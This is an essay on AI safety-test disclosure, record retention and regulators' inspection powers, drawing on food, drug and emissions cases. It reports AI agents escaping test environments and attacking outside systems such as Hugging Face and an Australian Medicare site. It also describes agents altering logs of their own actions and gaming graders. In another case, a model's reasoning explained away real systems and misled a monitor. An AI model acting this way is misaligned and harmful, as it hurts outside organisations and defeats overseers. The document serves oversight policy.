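Suppose that a developer tests a model on 100 dangerous tasks, and that under its framework a score of 15% or more calls for extra safeguards. The model solves 20% of the tasks on average. Its score varies from run to run, because such models choose their words partly at random. If each task has a one-in-five chance of success, the standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the average, is

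√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A single run would fall below the threshold only about 8% of the time.

Now suppose the developer runs the test ten times and reports the lowest score. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the reported score will average 20 − 1.54 × 4, or about 14%. The chance that at least one of the ten runs falls below 15% is about 57%. If the lowest score is 14%, the developer can truthfully report that the model solved 14% of the tasks in a test with a threshold of 15%. An inspector who read all the transcripts of that run would count 14 successes. Repeating the test might not settle the matter either. If the inspector's own run gave 20%, the developer could reply that two honest runs differ by 6 points or more about a third of the time. The inspector needs to know that there were nine other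 runs.

This can happen without the developer planning it. A team that gets 21% may suspect a fault in the test software, fix something and rerun the test, then stop looking for faults once the score is 14%. Each step is defensible, but a team that rechecks only unwelcome results will end up with much the same number as one that deliberately picks the lowest.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a score chosen in this way could well be misleading. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the team that kept fixing its software would have a defence. In Europe, the duty to report all relevant results should cover the other nine runs. However, the random samples would not reveal a breach, because the developer would draw them from the run it reported.

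Allowing more attempts per task can also raise a score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers report, mentions "pass@5" results among the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. On this measure, a model solves a task if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its pass@5 score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it always solves the same 20 tasks out of 100 and never the rest, its score stays at 20%. The higher figure is usually more useful in a test for danger, because an attacker can try again. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the model had can learn little from a score of 20%.

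### Retests at the Peanut Corporation of America

The Peanut Corporation of America did something similar with real samples. Its plant in Blakely, Georgia, made peanut butter and peanut paste for other food companies. In the winter of 2008–09, investigators traced a *Salmonella* outbreak to the plant. The outbreak caused 714 known illnesses in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths.

The company tested its products, and a laboratory found *Salmonella* about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. In some of these cases, the company had another sample tested, got a negative result and shipped the goods. It shipped other lots before the results arrived, and some customers received false certificates.

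The retests are more instructive, because a certificate based on one could be correct. *Salmonella* forms clumps in peanut butter, and a laboratory tests only a small sample. Suppose one in five samples from a contaminated batch tests positive. A single retest will then be negative 80% of the time, and a company that allows itself two retests has a 96% chance of getting at least one negative. A negative retest does not invalidate the original positive, and a customer who saw both results would have refused the batch.

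Georgia's inspectors visited the plant several times in 2008 and noted only minor problems. They did not see the positive results, which the company had no duty to report. AIB International, an auditing firm paid by the company, rated the plant "superior" that year. The positive results came out in January 2009, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a 2002 bioterrorism law to demand the company's records. Other manufacturers had to recall thousands of products containing the peanuts, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. In 2014 a jury convicted its head, Stewart Parnell, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

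Georgia changed its law in 2009 to require food manufacturers to tell the state within 24 hours if a test finds contamination that could make the food dangerous. Under that rule, the company would have had to report the positive result even if a retest was negative.

### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

Measuring how much a body of reports leaves out usually requires a second, fuller set of records. The FDA has such records for drug trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States registers with the FDA the trials it will rely on, states in advance how it will analyse them, and later submits the results. The company has much more freedom over what it publishes in medical journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants,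 with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals.

| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles reported positive results for 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA's files showed positive results for 38 of 74 (51%). The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials, all 12 drugs still did better than a placebo.

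The 11 trials in the third column show that a published article can be incomplete even if all its figures are accurate. Their articles tended to depart from the company's planned analysis and emphasize one with better results. Turner and colleagues could not establish who was responsible for the missing trials, since companies may have held back articles and journals may have rejected them.

The study was possible only because the FDA's list of trials existed before anyone knew the results. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules on Model Reports require a developer to register each safety test before running it. Some researchers would like something similar. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites an earlier checklist under which testers would register their analysis in advance and specify their prompting methods and computing budget.

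### What is missing from AI model reports

Without a list of that kind, people who study AI model reports have to compare them with a checklist of what they ought to cover. They can spot a missing section this way but not a missing result, so their findings probably understate how much the reports leave out.

Model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, often cover safety only briefly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned safety evaluation but few described it in any depth, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, which is how well people can understand how the model reaches its answers. The sample included models of many types and sizes, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

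The larger companies' system cards have other gaps. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that their sections, measures and risk categories differ so much that comparing companies is extremely difficult. Most of the cards describe the model but leave out the systems around it, such as access controls, logging and isolation, which failed when OpenAI's models got out of their test environment.

Outside tests might fill some of the gaps, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods, and that by some analyses the quality of reporting has declined. Some evaluators, including METR, help by publishing details themselves.

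*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a tool for scoring how completely companies document their evaluations. It warns that a test can score well while leaving out information that exists only in internal process records. The number of discarded runs is one example of such information. The paper also warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score for documentation as proof that the testing was good.

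It is not yet clear whether the new laws have helped. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess their effects in detail. California already wants to go further. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state recommended legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

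### A complaint about OpenAI's framework

Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and may not mislead the public about whether they have done so. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

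OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. According to the company, the framework requires those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

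The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied that rating anyway. It had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, but there it treated the model as below the threshold. This does not prove that OpenAI misread the framework, which it had written itself. The two sides disagreed more about what the framework required than about what OpenAI had done, so an official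 who saw every test record would still have had to decide what the framework meant.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A stricter duty to disclose results may not be an improvement, because a company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed this in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

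Suppose half the products of a certain type are safe. Buyers pay $100 for one they know is safe, $40 for one they know is dangerous, and $70 if they know only that the odds are even. If the law requires companies to disclose every result, a company that tests gets $100 half the time and $40 half the time, an average of $70. A company that doesn't test also gets $70 and saves the cost of the test, so no company tests.

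If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers are suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it hid a bad result or never tested, so suppose they pay $60 for its product. Testing then brings in $100 if the result is good and $60 if it is bad. If each is equally likely, that averages $80, compared with $60 for not testing. Any company that can test for less than $20 will do so, and buyers will learn that some products are safe that would otherwise have gone untested. However, some companies will also knowingly sell dangerous products without disclosing the results.

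Polinsky and Shavell conclude that compulsory disclosure is better for any given amount of information, but voluntary disclosure may produce more information, which can outweigh the advantage of compulsion. The result depends on who pays for accidents. If a company must compensate everyone its product harms, whether or not it was careless, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference because the company bears the cost of the danger itself.

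AI developers test to improve their models and avoid disasters of their own, not only to inform buyers as the example assumes. A high score for finding software flaws also appeals to customers who defend computer networks. The argument is stronger for tests with little commercial use, such as long trials of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. These trials are expensive, and an alarming result can delay a release.

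The usual reply is that the law should also require testing, so that a company can't save money by staying ignorant. Georgia did this after the peanut scandal, when it authorised its agriculture department to require both testing and the reporting of contamination. The EU's Code also requires developers to run evaluations. SB 53 does this only in part. A large developer has to assess catastrophic risks and follow its framework, but it writes the framework itself, and its transparency report covers the assessments it made under that framework. It could therefore report less by promising fewer tests, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

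A company that is required to test its models can still test them badly, unless the law also sets a standard for the testing. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time, extra training or more attempts. The Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, and the developer must describe them in its Model Report. An official can easily confirm that a test took place, but it is much harder to tell from a description whether the testers were trying to get a high score.

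## What test records must be kept

The test record usually shows how hard the testers tried, if the developer still has it. A result is a single finding, such as 14 tasks solved out of 100. A summary is somebody's account of one or more results. The raw record contains all of the test's inputs and outputs. An official who has the record can recompute the score and judge whether the summary is fair, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the summary.

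To reconstruct a test, the official would need:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Developers test many saved versions of a model, and these can behave differently |
| The system prompt, the standing instructions given before the task | A change of wording can change what the model attempts |
| The tools and surrounding software, including network settings | They determine what the model is able to do |
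| The questions | Test sets go through several versions, and developers sometimes use only part of one |
| The sampling settings | They control how random the model's answers are and how long it may reason |
| All transcripts, including the model's written reasoning | They show how the model reached each answer, or why it failed |
| The grading rules | They decide what counts as a success |
| Abandoned runs, with the reasons for stopping | Without them, nobody can tell whether the developer picked the score it liked |

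Several of these mattered in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks, when its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the published version of the test checks both that a model has the right answer and that it got there by the intended route. OpenAI's version checked only the answer. Two companies could therefore report ExploitGym scores that measure different things. OpenAI also allowed far more reasoning in some runs than its customers can buy. Companies may rewrite the prompts that come with the test, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it used.

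### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

Regulators of drugs and chemicals learned to ask for raw records after a fraud. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for their manufacturers. By some estimates it ran more than a third of such tests in the United States. The manufacturers passed its reports to regulators, who seldom asked for anything else. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, grew suspicious of an IBT study of the painkiller naproxen, and the agency sent inspectors to see the data behind it.

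IBT's laboratory notes did not support its reports. In one long study, many rats died in filthy conditions, and staff replaced them without saying so in the report. Other reports gave results for examinations that nobody had carried out. The abbreviation "TBD" in the notes meant "too badly decomposed". When regulators audited hundreds of IBT's studies, they rejected about seven in ten, often because the raw data was missing. A jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud in 1983. Reading the reports more carefully would probably not have exposed the fraud much sooner, since an invented table of rat weights looks much like a real one.

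The FDA proposed rules for "good laboratory practice" in November 1976 and made them final two years later. They cover safety studies that companies use to support applications to sell products. Before a study begins, the laboratory must write a protocol setting out what it will do, and the study's director must sign and explain any later change. Staff must record data promptly, date and sign it, and keep the original entry legible if they correct it. After the study, the laboratory must put the raw data in an archive with a named person in charge. For studies longer than four weeks, it must also keep a reserve sample of each batch of the substance it tested.

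A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work and compares the final report with the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule listing the start date and current status of every study in the laboratory. FDA inspectors may examine the laboratory and its records, and the agency will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection. The FDA can disqualify a laboratory if violations have undermined its studies and warnings would not be enough.

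### Which of these rules suit AI

The master schedule is probably the most useful of these rules for AI. A developer that ran a test ten times and reported the lowest score would have ten entries on its schedule, and an inspector could ask about the other nine. A protocol would help too, because the developer would have to state in advance how many runs it would do and which score it would report. Model weights are the equivalent of the reserve sample, because keeping them lets somebody test the same model again.

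When software runs thousands of tests overnight, automatic logs can replace most handwritten signatures, though a named person should still be responsible for the final report. A fixed protocol would not suit every kind of AI testing. People who attack a model to find its weaknesses have to follow up whatever they discover, and a plan written in advance could make them worse at it. The FDA's rules exempt basic exploratory studies. An AI rule could likewise apply in full only to the tests that a developer cites when it decides to release a model.

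Disqualification is harder to apply to AI developers. A drug company can take its work to another laboratory, but a developer that lost the right to test its own models would need an outsider with the access, computing power and skill to do the testing instead. The threat of disqualification would work better against the outside firms that developers hire.

A well-documented test can also be a poor one. In 2009 the biologist John Peterson Myers and colleagues criticised regulators for relying on a few industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, because the studies followed good laboratory practice. They argued that these studies used insensitive methods and that the regulators had set aside many academic studies that found harm. An AI developer could likewise keep every transcript of a test that was too easy or too badly run to reveal anything.

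### Retention periods in the AI laws

A retention duty is a legal duty to keep specified records for a set time. The AI rules differ more in which records these duties cover than in how long they last.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
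| California SB 53 | Whatever it removed from the documents it published | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | The full report of each yearly audit | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever it removed from the documents it published | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Information on tests and results, detailed enough for others to replicate the procedure | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |

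None of these rules expressly requires a developer to keep raw transcripts or old weights. A developer could keep an accurate description of a test for the required ten years but delete the transcripts the day after writing it. The Code discourages this indirectly, because the AI Office can ask for more samples of a model's output than the developer first supplied. A developer that had deleted all its transcripts would have none to give, although it could offer to run the test again.

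New York came closest to a real duty to keep test records. Its legislature passed the replication rule in June 2025 but then agreed with the governor to rewrite the act largely on California's model, which has no such rule. Even the original wording required only enough detail to repeat the procedure, so a company could have complied by keeping the questions, settings and scores and discarding the answers.

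The Illinois periods come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the first chamber. It gives the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer bar the auditor from copying it or taking it away. The audit report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and years later the report may be the only remaining evidence that this information existed.

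Other laws fill a small part of the gap. In the United States, it is a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started yet. But routine deletion by a company that expects no investigation is usually lawful, and most test transcripts look unimportant when they are new.

### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching its stored cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents because four of them hit the same target.

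The three incidents, the earliest from April, had gone unnoticed, including by the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July. The tests took place in an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The network settings and transcripts showed this access, whereas the prompt alone would have suggested that the test was sealed.

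Anthropic had kept the transcripts but had not read most of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even a random tenth of the transcripts from the 141,006 runs would more likely than not have included none of the six at issue.

The July search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after six months, it would probably never have discovered this incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about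 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the transcripts. In July it saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation. It now thinks that reasoning was biased, because Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet and tended to explain it away. Anthropic admits that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's statements.

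Anthropic could test this only because it still had the models. Its researchers restarted each one from points in the old transcripts, changed the evidence it was given, and observed what it did next. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model, an internal one, had originally stopped without being told to after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic had found encouraging. It carried on in most of the reruns, so someone with only the original transcript would have had good reason to judge it too favourably.

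The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead its reader. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. If inspectors use AI to read millions of transcripts, as they probably must, they will need to check the tested model's actions separately from its explanations.

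### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident also changed as the company went through its records. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model, which had been trying to get the solutions to a test. A week later it described the second model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) added that two outside testing partners had identified further incidents involving its models.

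OpenAI gave the fullest account on 26 August. It now traced the behaviour back to May and acknowledged that one of its teams had seen signs of it late that month. It added in its technical report that a security alert on 27 June had led staff to the test responsible, and that those on call had advised there was no need to stop it. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

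OpenAI's explanation of the models' motives had changed too. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the right answers, and that many kept going because they expected the grader to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reached a similar conclusion from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their report is little help in checking the company's account of May and June.

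OpenAI's review also uncovered a June intrusion into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts. The government had not spotted the breach itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will also investigate why.

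I would be unfair to conclude from this that OpenAI misled people in July.

Companies often get the first account of an incident wrong, and OpenAI corrected its own. A regulator who had only the July statement would not have known about the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could revise its account, and outsiders could check part of it, because the logs, alerts and messages that recorded those warnings survived.

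Other developers disclosed less. The software developer Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, notes that Google knew in July about three intrusions its Gemini model had made in May, but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

Some of the evidence belongs to the outside testers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario". The configuration files would resolve the discrepancy, but the retention duties in the table apply to developers, not to the firms that test for them.

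Government testers also need good records, including network logs, which can expose an incident before anyone has read the transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

### Making records hard to alter

A test record is weak evidence if its owner can edit it unnoticed. The AI model being tested may also tamper with the record. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had worked on altering the logs of their own actions. The software that writes the log should therefore run where the model cannot access it.

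The usual protection against later editing is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whatever the length of the file. If someone changes one comma in the file, the code changes completely, and no known method can find a different file with the same code. A developer can link its records by including the previous code in each new calculation:

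*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the latest record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code for everything before it, and H is the hash function. Editing the fifth record changes the fifth code and every later one.

The developer could still edit a record and recalculate the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest hash with a third party. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the date, which proves that the records existed by then. The third party learns nothing about the records' contents as long as the developer mixes a random number into each record before hashing it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short record, such as a score, and check the guess against the hash.

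An inspector can check one record without seeing all the others. The developer can hash the records in pairs, then hash the resulting codes in pairs, and continue until one code remains. For 141,006 records, this takes 18 rounds. To prove that a transcript belongs to the set, the developer shows the transcript and at most 18 codes. The inspector combines them and compares the result with the deposited code.

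None of this shows that a record was true when the developer made it, or that the developer recorded every run. IBT, for example, could have hashed the rat weights it invented. To make missing runs detectable, the developer would have to give each run a number and deposit that number before the run starts, much as a laboratory enters a study on its master schedule. Bills for computing time provide a further check, at least if another company owns the computers. Deposited codes also don't preserve the transcripts. If the developer deletes a transcript, its code proves only that the transcript existed. A third party could therefore hold an encrypted copy of the transcripts while the developer keeps the key.

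### Cost, privacy and theft

Storage is cheap compared with the cost of developing these models. Suppose Anthropic's 481 million transcripts average one megabyte each. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, they would cost about $10,000 a month to keep. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month. Keeping an old model usable costs more, since it may need software and chips the company has stopped using, and having people read the transcripts costs more still.

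Privacy is a stronger objection, because the records can contain real people's data even though most safety tests use invented tasks. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. Anthropic planned to publish only one transcript at first, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations affected. Trials with human volunteers also produce personal records. EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a retention duty would have to state what the records are for and when the developer must delete them.

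The most serious objection is the risk of theft. A transcript of a successful test may contain a working cyberattack or useful advice on making a pathogen, and the weights of a model without its safeguards could be used to produce much more of this material. A rule that made developers keep every version they tested would give thieves more to steal. OpenAI's treatment of its prototype suggests a compromise, because it deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, but did not report deleting it. A law could require the same for any version whose test results a developer relied on for a release, with two people needed to unlock it. It could allow the developer to delete the many other versions it tested.

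Another reason for developers to delete records, though one they are less likely to mention, is that transcripts can become evidence in a lawsuit or a prosecution. Australia is already considering whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime. American cattle farmers worried about tracing records for the same reason. A company that voluntarily keeps everything takes on a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by deleting its transcripts every month. A retention duty that applied to both would remove the competitor's advantage.

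## What an inspection right lets a regulator see

A developer can keep every transcript for ten years without showing any to a regulator. Officials' access depends on their inspection powers, which range from requesting documents by letter to stationing staff permanently at the company.

### Five levels of inspection

The mildest power is to demand documents, which the FDA used in January 2009 to obtain the Peanut Corporation of America's laboratory results. A demand takes officials little effort and can cover records from years earlier, but they rely on the company to do the searching and have to know what to ask for. A regulator who asks an AI developer for a test result may get only the lowest of ten runs, but should get all ten by asking for every run, including those the developer abandoned.

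Some regulators can also question staff, who often know things that nobody wrote down. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets an inspector require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The person questioned can choose someone to attend, and the inspector decides whether anyone else may. Prosecutors can't use the answers against the person who gave them. With these protections, an engineer might be fairly willing to explain why a team stopped looking for faults once a score fell below the threshold.

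Entering premises unannounced lets officials search for evidence before anyone can remove it. EU competition officials do this in "dawn raids" on companies they suspect of fixing prices. They may search offices, copy files and seal rooms overnight. In 2006 they sealed a room at E.ON, a German energy company, and the next morning found signs that the seal had been disturbed. E.ON blamed a cleaning product, among other things. The European Commission fined it €38 million without having to show that any document was missing. Surprise is less useful against an AI developer, whose records may be on servers in another country, although officials in the building can still search desks and laptops.

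Officials who test a product themselves depend much less on the company's account of it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that some Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the legal limit. California's Air Resources Board ran its own tests and repeated them after Volkswagen offered a software fix. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the official laboratory test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Regulators had long had the right to test these cars, but the software was written to recognise their standard procedure. An AI model may also recognise a test, so a right to test it is more useful if the regulator can choose the method.

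The most intrusive arrangement puts the regulator's staff on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they see the daily work as well as what the operator prepares for visitors. They can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had, over years, eaten a hole about six inches deep into the reactor's steel lid. In AI, outsiders have this kind of access only where a developer has agreed to it.

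A regulator can have a stronger power without having all the milder ones. For example, the EU's AI Office can examine a model, including its weights, but has no general right to enter the developer's premises.

### The EU procedure

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it makes little practical difference that the AI Act assigns some powers to the Office and others to the Commission. Articles 91 to 93 set out the procedure in three stages.

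An inspection starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, officials can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to write, and any additional information they need to judge whether the developer complies. They may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply and by when, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A developer that answers through its lawyers remains responsible for what they write.

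The request closes a loophole in ordinary reporting. A developer that left nine test runs out of its Model Report could argue that it had judged them irrelevant. If officials then ask for all the runs and the developer supplies only one, its answer is incomplete, and it can no longer justify the omission by calling the other runs irrelevant. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if the developer doesn't answer at all, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine.

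The next stage is an evaluation of the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows this if the information from the first stage is insufficient to judge compliance. It also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers of large-scale harm such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In that case, officials don't have to show that the documents were insufficient. Such an evaluation would usually follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the developer's consent. Before asking for access, it may question the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

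*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, then lets the Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93 gives the Commission a general power to require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mostly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. That power does not cover Article 55, which requires developers to test the most powerful models and reduce their risks. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking Article 55 without first evaluating the model, but a fine does not by itself make a model safer. To request better safeguards, it apparently needs an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so officials may have to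 test the model rather than rely on correspondence.

### Access to weights, code and servers

Article 92 mentions only access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. This left the limits of an inspector's access open to dispute. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

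Officials can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, depending on what the evaluation is for. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they use the model. They may be given all the access that the developer's own employees have, and the list of what they can request is open-ended. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer cannot meet its obligation by providing a connection too slow for serious testing.

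This is much more access than a customer gets. When a customer's test gives a low score, the cause may be the model itself, its safeguards or poor elicitation. An inspector with employee-level access could switch off the safeguards, give the model better tools and train it further to see whether the score rises. However, these rules cover access to the model. To get transcripts of the developer's own past tests, a regulator would more naturally make a request under Article 91, which would work only if the developer had kept them.

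The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the inspectors' questions might train the model to do well on them, or prepare its answers before the findings arrived. But if a model got out of a test environment during an official evaluation, the developer's logs would be some of the best evidence of what had happened, so the inspectors should keep detailed logs of their own.

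Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, whether the Commission has appointed them before, and what contracts they have had over at least the previous 12 months with the developer concerned or any other developer. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout. The developer can object to an expert and give reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if those reasons clearly prove that the expert does not qualify.

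Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. It can use these measures to keep a model off the EU market, but they would do little about a model that its developer uses only in its own offices in California.

The regulation allows five years for imposing a fine. A request for information or for access to the model restarts this period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. Ten years also happens to be how long developers must keep descriptions of their tests under the Code of Practice.

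### Entry to premises

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the new regulation lets officials enter a developer's premises to inspect a general-purpose model. The AI Office can enter premises to inspect AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models, such as ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's models.

An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, added the power to inspect, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* reproduces the text in full. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records on any medium, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is needed. While ministers were negotiating the amendment,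 the news agency Agence Europe compared the proposed powers to those in competition law, and the final list closely resembles the rules for dawn raids.

The European Commission's *Article 75* limits the power to systems developed by the same company, or group of companies, as the model they are based on, and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The first category has exceptions, such as systems for critical infrastructure and some for law enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell products based on their own models, so officials could enter their European offices to investigate those products.

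It is less clear whether officials could also look for model test records during an inspection. Article 75a allows them to use what they collect for the purposes of the whole AI Act, which includes the duties on models. But they can inspect only when they are investigating a system, and a developer's lawyers would surely object if an inspection of a chatbot became a search for its model's abandoned test runs. The power also applies only within the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

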